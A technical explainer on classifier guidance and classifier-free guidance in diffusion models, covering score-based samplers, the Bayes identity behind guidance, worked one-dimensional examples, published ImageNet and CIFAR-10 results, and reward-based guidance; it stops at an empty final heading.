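# Classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance: adding a target to diffusion sampling

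## How does a diffusion model turn noise into a sample?

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates new data, most often images, by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. Training mixes noise into real images and teaches the network to estimate that noise. On its own, the trained network produces images like those in its training data, and the user can't choose which one comes out. Guidance lets the user influence the result by adding a term at each denoising step that pushes the partly denoised sample towards a target, such as the class label "horse" or a line of text. Classifier guidance computes this term from the gradient of a separate classifier. Classifier-free guidance computes it from the difference between two predictions of the diffusion model, one with the target as input and one without.

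Guidance therefore adds a target, or objective, during sampling. An objective is *separable* if it sits in a component that we can remove or inspect without altering the generator, meaning the trained diffusion model before any guidance. It is *swappable* if we can replace it with another objective and the same generator then makes samples for the new one without retraining. An objective that we can remove but not replace is separable but not swappable. Which of these properties guidance has depends on what the generator computes at each step.

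### Adding noise and learning to estimate it

The forward process, from data to noise, has no trainable parts. In the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, made standard, a noisy image at noise level t is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the clean image (level t = 0) as a list of pixel values, and ε is a list of the same length whose entries are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. As t rises, ᾱ_t falls from close to 1 towards 0, so the image fades while the noise grows. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 levels, and on their schedule about 0.6% of the image's original amplitude remains at the last one.

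Each training step draws a clean image, a level t and some noise ε at random, and computes x_t with the formula above. The network receives x_t and t and returns an estimate ε̂ of the noise. The loss is the squared difference between ε̂ and ε. Many different clean images could have led to the same x_t, so the network cannot recover ε exactly. The mean minimizes the expected squared error, so a perfectly trained network returns the average of all the noise that could have produced x_t, weighted by how probable each possibility is.

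Papers on diffusion models often report two metrics of image quality. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones after a standard image classifier encodes both, so lower is better. The Inception Score is high when that classifier labels each generated image confidently and the labels vary across the set. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, Ho and colleagues reached an FID of 3.17 and an Inception Score of 9.46 by training with the plain squared error. Training with the weighting across noise levels that the theory prescribes gave 13.51 and 7.67. FID also depends on which real images are used for comparison. The 3.17 was measured against the training images, and the same model scored 5.24 against the test images.

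### From predicted noise to the score

Let p_t(x) be the probability density of noisy data at noise level t. The *score* is the gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log p_t(x), taken with respect to the sample x. For an image, it is a vector with one component per pixel value, and it points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. Multiplying the density by a constant leaves the score unchanged, so computing the score doesn't require normalising the density over all possible images, which would be infeasible.

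The predicted noise is the score in other units. If the clean image were known, x_t would follow a normal distribution centred on √ᾱ_t · x_0 with variance 1 − ᾱ_t, and the gradient of its log-density would be −(x_t − √ᾱ_t · x_0)/(1 − ᾱ_t). By the forward formula that equals −ε/√(1 − ᾱ_t). The clean image is not known, so the true score is the average of this expression over every clean image that could lie behind x_t. That average involves exactly the mean noise that the network learns to return:

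∇ log p_t(x_t) = −ε̂ / √(1 − ᾱ_t)

A network that estimates noise well has therefore learned the score at every noise level, although nobody ever computed a density.

The same quantity gives the *expected clean sample*, the average of all the clean images that could have become x_t. Solving the forward formula for x_0, with ε̂ in place of ε, yields

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t = (x_t + (1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇ log p_t(x_t)) / √ᾱ_t

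Statisticians call the second form Tweedie's formula. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one uphill step on the log-density of noisy data, with the noise variance as the step size. At high noise, the expected clean sample is a blur because it averages many plausible images. Ho and colleagues observed that its large shapes settle first and its details last as the noise is removed.

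### Running the process backwards

Once the score is available at every level, there are two ways to get from noise to data, one random and one deterministic. Both are easiest to state if the noise level rises continuously instead of in 1,000 jumps. The forward process is then a stochastic differential equation (SDE), a rule of motion that combines a steady drift with continual random jolts:

dx = f(x, t) dt + g(t) dw

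The drift f does the fading, g sets the strength of the jolts, and dw is a tiny normal random increment. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, built a sampler on a 1982 theorem by Brian Anderson, according to which the reverse of such a process is again an SDE:

dx = [f(x, t) − g(t)² ∇ log p_t(x)] dt + g(t) dw̄

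Time now runs from the highest noise level down to 0, so dt is negative and the minus sign in front of the score moves the sample uphill, towards denser regions. The score is the only ingredient that depends on the data. They paired this *reverse SDE* with a second equation that has no random part, the *probability-flow ODE* (an ordinary differential equation):

dx = [f(x, t) − ½ g(t)² ∇ log p_t(x)] dt

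The reverse SDE adds random jolts and has a score term of g² times the score, while the ODE has no jolts and half that score term. The jolts spread the density out just as a steady downhill drift of ½g² times the score would. This offsets half of the SDE's uphill drift, leaving the same net effect on the density as the ODE. Lai and colleagues prove that if the two processes start from the same noise distribution, they have the same distribution at every noise level. Their individual paths still differ, because the starting noise completely determines the ODE's sample, while the SDE can reach many different images from one start.

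That equality holds only with the exact score and infinitely small steps. With a learned score, the two equations define two separate model distributions, as *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) shows. Finite steps also make the results differ. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues ran both equations on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 steps. When the forward process fades the image, as above, the SDE scored an FID of 3.21 and the ODE 3.59. When the forward process only adds noise, the SDE scored 4.79 and the ODE 15.41.

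In practice a sampler takes discrete steps. The random one that Ho and colleagues use, known as DDPM after their paper, is a discretised reverse SDE. Writing β_t for the variance of the noise that the forward process adds at step t (between 0.0001 and 0.02 on their schedule), it reads

x_{t−1} = (x_t + β_t · ∇ log p_t(x_t)) / √(1 − β_t) + √β_t · z

The sample moves up the score, the division undoes one step of fading, and z is fresh normal noise. The step adds noise because the move up the score is at full strength, and without the noise the samples would bunch too tightly.

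The deterministic counterpart is DDIM, from Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*. It computes the expected clean sample and then puts noise back at the next lower level, reusing the predicted noise instead of drawing any:

x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · x̂_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) · ε̂

DDIM uses the same trained network as DDPM. As the steps shrink, it follows the probability-flow ODE, though with few steps it differs from the most obvious discretisation of that equation. Its advantage is speed. On CIFAR-10, DDIM had an FID of 13.36 with ten steps, compared with 41.07 for the random sampler. With 1,000 steps the scores were 4.04 and 4.73, and a noisier variant of the random sampler was better than both at 3.17. Starting from the same noise, DDIM runs of 20 and 1,000 steps mostly gave images with the same overall content but different details.

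### Adding a condition

Everything so far draws from the whole data distribution. Suppose instead that the sample should match a condition c, which may be a label, a text or a goal. Both samplers work unchanged if the score of the conditional density, ∇ log p_t(x_t | c), takes the place of the unconditional score. Bayes' rule connects the two densities:

p_t(x_t | c) = p_t(x_t) · p_t(c | x_t) / p(c)

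Take logarithms, so that the products become sums, and then take the gradient with respect to x_t. The term log p(c) does not depend on x_t and drops out. What remains is the identity on which all of guidance rests:

∇ log p_t(x_t | c) = ∇ log p_t(x_t) + ∇ log p_t(c | x_t)

The conditional score is the unconditional score plus the gradient of the log-probability of c given the noisy sample, which a *noise-level classifier* estimates. This identity is exact at every noise level. In their paper on stochastic differential equations, Song and colleagues used it to generate CIFAR-10 images of chosen classes by combining a generator trained without labels with a classifier trained separately on noisy images. Guidance multiplies the gradient term by a guidance weight γ, where γ = 0 ignores the condition and γ = 1 is plain conditional sampling.

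The sum has one term for the generator and one for the target, but the target term also depends on the distribution that the generator has learned. The probability that a noisy sample belongs to c is an average over the clean samples that could have produced it, and which clean samples those are depends on that distribution.

### An example in one dimension

Two overlapping bell curves are enough to see all of this with numbers. Fix one noise level and let the noisy data have the density

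p(x) = ½ N(−1, 1) + ½ N(+1, 1)

where N(m, 1) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1. Data that take only the values −1 and +1 have this density after someone adds noise of variance 1 without any fading. The condition c is "right-hand component".

Given c, the density is N(+1, 1). Its logarithm is −(x − 1)²/2 plus a constant, and the slope of that logarithm is the conditional score, **1 − x**. The unconditional score is an average of the scores of the two components, 1 − x and −1 − x, weighted by the probabilities that a point at x came from the right or the left component. The probability for the right component is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), and the average simplifies to **−x + tanh x**, where tanh is the S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1. Subtracting the unconditional score from the conditional score leaves 1 − tanh x. Differentiating the logarithm of 1/(1 + e^(−2x)) gives the same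 expression, as the identity requires.

| x | Probability of "right" | Unconditional score | Conditional score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 98.2% | −1.036 | −1 | 0.036 |

At x = 0 the sample could belong to either component. The two components pull it equally hard in opposite directions, so the unconditional score is zero and the entire push comes from the condition. At x = 2 the sample almost certainly belongs to the right-hand component already, so the condition changes the score very little. The conditional and unconditional scores both point left there, because 2 is to the right of that component's centre.

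With no fading and a noise variance of 1, the general formula gives the expected clean sample as x plus the score. Without the condition, this equals tanh x, which is 0 at x = 0, even though no data point has that value. With the condition, it equals 1 for every x.

In a denoising step that lowers the noise variance from 1 to 0.9, the reverse SDE moves the sample by 0.1 times the score and adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32. The ODE moves it by 0.05 times the score and adds no noise. With the condition, the score moves a sample at x = 0 to the right by 0.1 under the SDE and 0.05 under the ODE, and following the ODE down to zero noise takes the sample to +1. Without the condition, the score at x = 0 is zero at every noise level, so the ODE leaves the sample there, midway between the two data values. The probability of starting at exactly that point is zero, and the noise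 added in the SDE's first step would move the sample away from it.

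## How does a classifier's gradient change a denoising step?

In the one-dimensional example, a formula gave the gradient of the condition's log-probability. Nobody has such a formula for photographs, so classifier guidance computes the gradient from a neural network trained to estimate the probability. At each denoising step, the gradient shifts the mean of the distribution from which the sampler draws the next, slightly cleaner sample, and the rest of the step is unchanged.

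### From a second function to a trained classifier

Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015) introduced diffusion models in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, and in the same paper showed how to sample from the product of the learned distribution p(x) and a second function r(x). They multiplied the distribution at every noise level by r and showed that, when the denoising steps are small, this shifts only the mean of each step. In one example, they replaced the central 100 × 100 pixels of a photograph of tree bark with noise and used an r that fixed the known pixels and was constant over the missing ones. The model filled the hole and continued a crack that ran into it from the left.

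Their r was the same function at every noise level, but the probability of a class depends on the noise level. In the one-dimensional example, a sample at x = 1 has an 88% probability of belonging to the right-hand component when the noise variance is 1, and nearly 100% when the noise is almost gone. Song and colleagues therefore gave their CIFAR-10 classifier the noise level as a second input, so that one network could work at every level. They also applied the method to generators of bedroom and church images, to fill in missing regions and to colour grey pictures. In these tasks the known pixels are the condition, and no classifier is needed.

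*Efficient Controllable Diffusion via Optimal Classifier Guidance* (2025) writes the guided reverse SDE with an arbitrary vector function added to the score. Setting that function to zero gives back the original generator.

*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) applied classifier guidance to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), then the best image generators, had a setting that traded some variety for more convincing pictures. Diffusion models had no such setting, and Dhariwal and Nichol wanted the classifier to provide one.

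### Deriving the shift

The generator's step from x_t to x_{t−1} draws from a normal distribution N(μ, Σ). In the DDPM sampler, μ is (x_t + β_t · score)/√(1 − β_t) and Σ is β_t for every pixel. We want the same step given the condition c. Bayes' rule gives

p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = p(x_{t−1} | x_t) · p(c | x_{t−1}, x_t) / p(c | x_t)

The denominator does not depend on x_{t−1}, so for this step it is a constant. The second factor also simplifies. The forward process made x_t by adding noise to x_{t−1}, and that noise had nothing to do with the label. Anyone who knows x_{t−1} learns nothing more about c from x_t, so p(c | x_{t−1}, x_t) equals p(c | x_{t−1}). This leaves

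p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ∝ p(x_{t−1} | x_t) · p(c | x_{t−1})

Up to here everything is exact. However, a normal density multiplied by a neural classifier has no simple form to sample from. Its logarithm is

−½ (x_{t−1} − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x_{t−1} − μ) + log p(c | x_{t−1}) + constant

Since Σ is small, x_{t−1} almost always lands close to μ, and near μ a straight line can stand in for the log-classifier:

log p(c | x_{t−1}) ≈ log p(c | μ) + (x_{t−1} − μ)ᵀ g

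where g is the gradient of the log-classifier at μ. Inserting this and completing the square gives

−½ (x_{t−1} − μ − Σg)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x_{t−1} − μ − Σg) + constant

The leftover term ½ gᵀΣg does not depend on x_{t−1} and joins the constant. The result is the log-density of N(μ + Σg, Σ), which has the same spread as the generator's own step and a mean shifted by Σg. Dhariwal and Nichol also multiply the gradient by a scale s, which corresponds to raising the classifier's probability to the power s. The guided step is then

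x_{t−1} ~ N(μ + sΣg, Σ)

For a generator trained without labels, s is the guidance weight γ. The shift grows with Σ, so the classifier moves the sample furthest where the generator's step has the most variance. Adding s·g to the score in the DDPM formula gives the same shift to within about 1% on the usual schedule, so this derivation and the score identity lead to nearly the same sampler. The derivation evaluates the gradient at μ, while the score identity and the algorithm that Dhariwal and Nichol print evaluate it at x_t. The two points merge as the steps shrink.

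### How strong is the push?

In the one-dimensional example, the gradient of the log-classifier can be written as

2 · (1 − p(c | x))

The gradient is 1 at x = 0, where the classifier is undecided, and 0.036 at x = 2, where it is almost certain of the target class. At x = −2, where it is almost certain of the wrong class, the gradient is 1.96, close to its maximum of 2. The gradient therefore shrinks as the classifier becomes more certain of the target class.

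In the step that lowers the noise variance from 1 to 0.9, Σ is 0.1. With s = 1, the shift at x = 2 is therefore less than 0.004, far below the standard deviation of the step's random noise, about 0.32. Dhariwal and Nichol saw something similar in images. When they fixed the starting noise and raised the scale from 0 to 5.5, some images changed drastically while others hardly changed. A shift that shrinks as the classifier's probability for the target class nears 1 would produce this pattern.

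The straight-line approximation assumes that the log-classifier curves little over the width of one step. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues state that this holds if the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives of log r are much smaller in magnitude than those of Σ⁻¹. Dhariwal and Nichol argue that the assumption is reasonable with many steps, because Σ goes to zero and Σ⁻¹ grows without limit as the number of steps increases.

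In the example, the second derivative of the log-classifier is at most 1 in magnitude, while Σ⁻¹ is 10, so the assumption holds. With the unguided mean at x = 0, the exact product of the normal density and the classifier peaks at 0.091, close to the formula's 0.1. With s = 10, the second derivative's maximum magnitude grows tenfold to equal Σ⁻¹, and the assumption fails. The formula shifts the mean by 1.0, but the exact product peaks at about 0.52. A larger scale therefore needs smaller steps for the approximation to hold.

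### The deterministic version

DDIM, the deterministic sampler, adds no noise, so Σ is zero and there is no normal distribution whose mean could move. Dhariwal and Nichol instead change the score, as Song and colleagues had done, and convert the result back into predicted noise:

ε̂_guided = ε̂ − s · √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇ log p(c | x_t)

The DDIM step then uses ε̂_guided in place of ε̂ and is otherwise unchanged. The formula for ε̂_guided has a minus sign because noise and score point in opposite directions.

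The change also moves the expected clean sample by s · (1 − ᾱ_t)/√ᾱ_t times the gradient. In the example at x = 0, a scale of 1 moves it from 0 to the correct value of 1. A scale of 10 moves it to 10, though the data contain only −1 and +1. At that scale, a probability-flow step that lowers the variance from 1 to 0.9 moves the sample by only 0.5, and the sampler then computes a new, weaker push from the new position.

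### What happened on ImageNet

Dhariwal and Nichol built their classifier from the half of the generator's architecture that shrinks the image, and trained it on images noised with the generator's schedule. At 256 × 256 resolution, the classifier had 54 million parameters and took 46 days of computation on a single V100 graphics chip, while the generator had 554 million parameters and took 916 days. Both generators in the comparison below, one with class labels and one without, were trained for 2 million iterations. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of the real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones.

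| Generator | Scale s | Weight γ | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without labels | none | 0 | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without labels | 1 | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without labels | 10 | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| With labels | none | 1 | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| With labels | 1 | 2 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| With labels | 10 | 11 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

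These figures date from 2021, but the relation between the rows is still useful. The 4.59 was better than the 6.95 of BigGAN-deep, the strongest GAN in the comparison. Dhariwal and Nichol reached 3.94 by guiding a model that generates smaller images and enlarging its output with a second diffusion model.

In the two rows with γ = 1, the generator without labels at scale 1 had an FID of 33.03, and the generator with labels and no guidance had an FID of 10.94. If every part were exact, both would sample the true conditional distribution and their FIDs would agree. At scale 1, the guided generator also did worse than the same generator without guidance, and only a scale of 10 brought it near the generator trained with labels.

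The class-conditional generator already samples p(x | c), so classifier guidance applies the condition a second time. Guidance at scale 1 still cut its FID by more than half. A perfect conditional generator would already match the real images, and guidance could only move its samples away from them. The improvement therefore means that guidance made up for some of the generator's errors. Guidance also reduced variety, as recall fell from 0.63 to 0.52 at scale 1 and to 0.32 at scale 10. FID measures both quality and variety, so it was best at scale 1.

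The derivation doesn't predict the best scale, which came from trial and error. With 250 steps it was 0.5 for images of 128 × 128 pixels, 1 for 256 × 256 and 4 for 512 × 512. With 25 DDIM steps the values were 1.25, 2.5 and 9.

Dhariwal and Nichol also tested whether scaling up the whole score of an ImageNet generator, rather than only the classifier's part, would work. Precision and recall were both low, and the images were smooth and blurry.

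### When the classifier says 50% and the picture is wrong

In early experiments with the generator trained without labels, Dhariwal and Nichol used a scale of 1, as Bayes' rule prescribes. The classifier gave the final images a probability of around 50% for the wanted class, which is high with 1,000 classes, but the images did not look like that class. For "Pembroke Welsh corgi", the samples at scale 1 are not convincing corgis, while most of those at scale 10 are. Raising the scale also brought the classifier's probabilities close to 100%.

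Classifier guidance defines its target only through the classifier's output for a label such as "corgi", so it pushes the image toward whatever raises that output. The classifier was trained to tell 1,000 kinds of photograph apart, and a few patches of the right texture may be enough for that, even if they don't form a dog.

Another problem is that guidance uses the classifier's gradient, while the training loss depends only on its probabilities. Two classifiers can give nearly the same probabilities on noisy photographs and still have different gradients, just as a smooth curve and a jagged one can pass through the same points. During guided sampling, the classifier also receives images from an imperfect generator, which differ from the noisy photographs it was trained on. This mismatch is larger for classifiers trained only on clean images.

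Dhariwal and Nichol show that a person and the classifier can disagree about the same images, and that a larger scale fixed the mismatch. The scale thus corrects for errors in the learned models, which the derivation from Bayes' rule treats as exact. The paper doesn't report what probability the classifier gave to real photographs of the same classes, so we can't tell how far below normal 50% was or whether the classifier was bad by ordinary standards.

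### Does the derivation rest on a false assumption?

In *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, Zhao and Schwing (2025) studied how much of a guided sample comes from the classifier and disputed the derivation. Their simplest data are single numbers from two classes, normally distributed around −1 and +1 with a variance of 0.05. They trained two classifiers and one generator, which saw no labels. One classifier was a small network with several layers, and the other was a single linear layer that received the noisy number and the noise level. They ran the generator from the same starting noise with each classifier, so any difference between the runs came from the classifier.

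With the multi-layer classifier, the sample paths bent away from the decision boundary at 0, where both classes are equally probable, and a larger scale bent them further. With the linear classifier at scale 1, a sizeable share of the samples in each class ended on the wrong side of the boundary.

The failure occurs because the true classifier's slope changes with the noise level. Let m_t = √ᾱ_t be the distance from 0 to each class centre at noise level t, and let v_t = 0.05 · ᾱ_t + 1 − ᾱ_t be the variance of each class there. The true log-odds of the right-hand class are 2 · m_t · x / v_t. Their slope is 40 for clean data and falls almost to 0 at the highest noise level. A single linear layer has the same slope at every level, so even if it correctly puts the boundary at 0, its gradient has the wrong size at almost every level. Zhao and Schwing conclude that the classifier dominates the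 result. It did in this experiment, which also shows that the gradient must have the right size at each noise level.

It follows from the formula that guidance drives sampling paths away from the boundary between classes. With two classes on a line, a push that raises the probability of one class must move the sample away from the boundary, or across it if the sample starts on the other class's side.

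#### The disputed line

Zhao and Schwing trace the problem to one line in Dhariwal and Nichol's appendix that defines the noising process as identical for data with and without a label. They object, asking "why should a conditional denoising process behave identical to an unconditional one?"

The objection is about denoising, but the line is only about noising, so it doesn't require the two denoising processes to match. The line is true by construction, because the computer draws the noise during training without using the label. It holds in Zhao and Schwing's own experiments too, because their noising process doesn't use the label. The denoising processes with and without the label do differ, and the classifier's factor is exactly that difference.

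Their data allow a check without any network. The true quantities at noise level t are:

- conditional score for the right-hand class: (m_t − x)/v_t
- unconditional score: (−x + m_t · tanh(m_t · x/v_t))/v_t
- classifier gradient: (m_t/v_t) · (1 − tanh(m_t · x/v_t))

The second and third formulas add up to the first for every x and every noise level. With m_t = v_t = 1, they reduce to those of the running example.

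#### Where the measured gap comes from

Zhao and Schwing trained a conditional generator and, separately, an unconditional generator with a classifier. They drew 20,000 samples from each setup with the same starting noise and compared them step by step. The samples differed for classes centred on ±1, ±0.5 and ±0.1.

Since the identity holds for the true densities, the gap must come from the approximations. Three separately trained networks each have their own errors, and the straight-line approximation is inexact for steps of finite size. The conditional process should also start from noise that still depends slightly on the label, but in practice the sampler starts from a plain normal distribution. Dhariwal and Nichol note in a footnote that they consider this difference negligible when the last noise level is high enough.

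The measurement doesn't show how much each source contributes to the gap. Comparing two conditional generators trained from different random starting weights would have been a useful control, since they would also disagree somewhat with no classifier involved. The experiment with two classifiers kept the generator and the steps fixed and still produced very different paths, so errors in the learned classifier are enough to cause a large gap. It is still unknown how much the finite steps add, but repeating the comparison with more steps would show this.

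Zhao and Schwing support their argument with a second comparison, on two-dimensional data shaped like branching trees. Classifier guidance at scale 1 gave samples clearly different from those of a plain conditional generator. But they had deliberately chosen a linear classifier that could not separate the intertwined branches, and they used scales of up to 400 to push the samples into the right class. The result shows how a poor classifier affects the samples and is not evidence against the identity.

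#### The same test without a classifier

Zhao and Schwing also ran the one-dimensional test with classifier-free guidance, which replaces the classifier's gradient with the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions. The paths again bent away from 0, but at lower weights. Classifier-free guidance distorted them strongly at γ = 2.5, whereas classifier guidance changed them only slightly at γ = 4. If the learned models were exact, both methods would add the same term at the same γ, so the difference in sensitivity is another effect of learning. Zhao and Schwing suspect that this comes from training one network with and without the condition, though they did not test it.

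On CIFAR-10, Zhao and Schwing used EDM, a strong diffusion model, which they retrained to run with and without labels. Its FID was 1.85 at γ = 1, 5.10 at γ = 1.75 and 16.34 at γ = 4, so it got worse with every increase in γ that they report. On ImageNet, Dhariwal and Nichol had found that increasing γ to 2 improved FID. Zhao and Schwing explain the difference by noting that the ten CIFAR-10 classes are easy to tell apart, so samples gain little from staying away from the class boundaries. It may matter just as much that EDM's samples were already very close to real images and had few errors for guidance to correct.

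Zhao and Schwing then trained a second model to move each guided sample towards similar real images. This lowered the FID from 16.34 to 7.49 at γ = 4 but raised it slightly, from 5.10 to 5.72, at γ = 1.75. In the AAAI version of the paper, Zhao and Schwing (2026) limited the finding about decision boundaries to one-dimensional data and presented the second model as the test of that finding on images. This test is weak because the model moves any stray sample towards real data, so the FID would improve whether or not the stray samples lay near a boundary.

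## What must the guiding function know about the generator?

Most functions that judge an image, such as a photo classifier, a score for how well a picture matches a caption or a formula for average brightness, expect a clean image. But guidance needs a gradient at every noise level, and that gradient depends both on the function and on which clean images the generator could still produce from the noisy one.

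### The exact guidance term

Let r(x_0) be a *reward*, a function that gives each clean sample a number, higher for samples closer to the target. The usual aim is to sample from the distribution

q(x_0) ∝ p(x_0) · exp(r(x_0))

where p is the generator's distribution. If two samples are equally probable under p and one has a reward that is higher by 1, that one is about 2.7 times as probable under q. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, describe q as the best compromise between two aims: a high average reward and a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p, which measures how much two distributions differ.

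Sampling from q requires the score of its noisy versions. Adding noise to q gives the density

q_t(x_t) ∝ ∫ p(x_0) · exp(r(x_0)) · p(x_t | x_0) dx_0

Bayes' rule turns p(x_0) · p(x_t | x_0) into p_t(x_t) · p(x_0 | x_t). The factor p_t(x_t) does not depend on x_0, so it moves in front of the integral, which becomes an average:

q_t(x_t) ∝ p_t(x_t) · E[exp(r(x_0)) | x_t]

Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

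∇ log q_t(x_t) = ∇ log p_t(x_t) + ∇ log E[exp(r(x_0)) | x_t]

The generator supplies the score ∇ log p_t(x_t), and the added term is the exact guidance. In *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved this identity and showed that several earlier methods use a different term.

The average covers every clean sample that could have become x_t, weighted by its probability given x_t. Running an exact reverse SDE from x_t many times would produce clean samples in the same proportions. Classifier guidance at γ = 1 is the special case r(x_0) = log p(c | x_0), where the average equals p(c | x_t), which a noise-level classifier estimates.

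### One reward, two generators

Suppose the data follow N(0, 1), the noise has variance 1 without any fading, and the reward is r(x_0) = −x_0², so samples near zero are better. Given x_t, the clean sample follows a normal distribution with mean x_t/2 and variance ½. For a normal distribution with mean m and variance v,

log E[exp(−x_0²)] = −m²/(1 + 2v) − ½ log(1 + 2v)

With m = x_t/2 and v = ½, this is −x_t²/8 plus a constant. Its gradient is −x_t/4, or −0.25 at x_t = 1.

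We can check the result without the average. Multiplying the density of N(0, 1) by exp(−x_0²) and normalizing gives N(0, 1/3), and adding the noise gives N(0, 4/3). The score of that distribution at 1 is −0.75. Without guidance, the noisy data follow N(0, 2), whose score at 1 is −0.5. The difference is again −0.25.

One shortcut applies the reward to the expected clean sample x̂_0 = x_t/2, which gives −x_t²/4 and a gradient of −0.5 at x_t = 1. Another applies the reward to the noisy sample as if it were clean, which gives a gradient of −2 at the same point. If the data have variance 4 instead, the clean sample has mean 0.8 · x_t and variance 0.8, and the results at x_t = 1 change as follows.

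| Data variance | Exact term | Reward at the expected clean sample | Reward at the noisy sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 4 | −0.49 | −1.28 | −2 |

The reward, the noise level and the position are the same in both rows, but the correct push is almost twice as strong in the second. No formula that uses only the reward could give both values. When the data vary more, a larger share of x_t comes from the data, so moving x_t changes the clean sample more.

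The shortcuts cause smaller errors at low noise. With data variance 1 and noise variance 0.01, the three gradients at x_t = 1 are −1.92, −1.96 and −2.

### The value function and Doob's h-transform

In control theory and reinforcement learning, a *value function* rates a state by the outcomes that can follow from it. The function log E[exp(r(x_0)) | x_t] is the value function for a partly denoised sample, and the exact guidance term moves the sample towards states with a higher value. Because the reward is inside an exponential, good outcomes count for more than they would in an ordinary average. For example, a noisy sample with an even chance of reward 10 or reward 0 has a value of about 9.3, although its average reward is 5.

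*A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) sums up this view as "guidance is control". The controller may change the drift of the reverse SDE, but each change is penalized by the KL divergence between the controlled and the original process. The best control adds g² times the gradient of the value function to the drift.

*Doob's h-transform*, a method from probability theory for conditioning a random process on how it ends, also leads to the same term. *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint* (Guo, Tang and Xu, 2026) uses it for conditions that every sample must meet. Let S be the set of permitted clean samples, and let h(x_t) be the probability that the unguided generator, starting from x_t, ends in S. Conditioning on ending in S multiplies the probability of each denoising step by h(x_{t−1})/h(x_t). The derivation of classifier guidance has the same ratio, with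 the probability of the label in place of h.

Steps towards states with a better chance of success therefore become more probable. In the earlier example with data at −1 and +1, let S contain only +1. A sample at 0 with noise variance 1 has h = 50%. If the variance falls to 0.9 and the sample moves to +0.1, h rises to 55.5%, so the conditioned process makes that step 1.11 times as often as the unguided one. It makes a step to −0.1 only 0.89 times as often. For very small steps, this change amounts to adding g² ∇ log h to the drift, which is the exact guidance term for a reward of 0 inside S and minus infinity outside it.

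The simple alternative, generating samples without guidance and discarding those outside S, also gives the correct distribution. But if one sample in a thousand falls in S, each accepted sample takes about a thousand complete runs.

### Scoring the expected clean sample

The sampler already computes x̂_0 at every step, so applying the reward to it needs no new network. Chung and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022 as *diffusion posterior sampling* (DPS). It reconstructs an image from a measurement y, such as a blurred copy, by replacing p(y | x_t) with p(y | x̂_0). *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Bansal et al., 2023) applied the idea to guides of any kind, to avoid the heavy computation of retraining each one on noisy images. The gradient has to pass through the generator as well as the guide, which takes more memory and time.

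The approximation replaces the average of a function with the function of an average. The difference is called the *Jensen gap*. According to *Decoupled Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems on Function Spaces* (2026), it vanishes only if the probability of the measurement is a linear function of the clean sample, and otherwise depends on the distribution of x_0 given x_t. Chung and colleagues derived an upper bound on the gap, which *HybridLinker* (2025) reproduces. The bound grows with the average distance between x̂_0 and the clean samples that could have produced x_t. But it covers only the probability of the measurement, as *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (2026) points out, while the sampler uses the gradient of the log-probability. *Provable Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inversion* (2025) treats the bias and the unreliable gradient as separate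 problems.

#### How far off are the samples?

Dandapanthula and Boffi analysed how these errors affect the finished samples when the data are normally distributed and the reward is −λ(x_0 − a)², which is highest at a. They studied *plug-in* estimates, which replace the exact average of exp(r) with its average over k clean samples drawn from p(x_0 | x_t). In this setting, a plug-in estimate with k = 1 has the same average effect as scoring the expected clean sample.

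In the example above, with data variance 1, λ = 1 and a = 0, the exact term produces samples with variance 1/3, while their formula for k = 1 gives e^(−2), about 0.14. If the reward instead peaks at a = 1, the exact term moves the mean from 0 to 0.67, while the plug-in estimate moves it to 1.08, past the reward's peak. Drawing more clean samples helps slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the distance between the results for k samples and for one sample grows no faster than the square root of log k.

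Their correction divides λ by 1 + 2λv, where v is the variance of the clean sample given x_t. This changes the push from −0.5 to −0.25 for data variance 1, and from −1.28 to −0.49 for data variance 4. Both corrected values match the exact ones in the table. The correction needs v, which is a property of the generator. Nobody knows v for photographs, so Dandapanthula and Boffi use a formula for normal data and tune the assumed data variance by hand.

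They tried the correction on FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. One reward was brightness inside a circle at the top right minus brightness elsewhere. Plain guidance raised it by removing a welder from the picture, while corrected guidance reached a high reward and kept the welder. Corrected guidance matched or beat plain guidance with k = 8, using an eighth of the computation per step. These comparisons rest largely on selected images, so they don't show whether the samples follow q.

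#### When the gradient is zero

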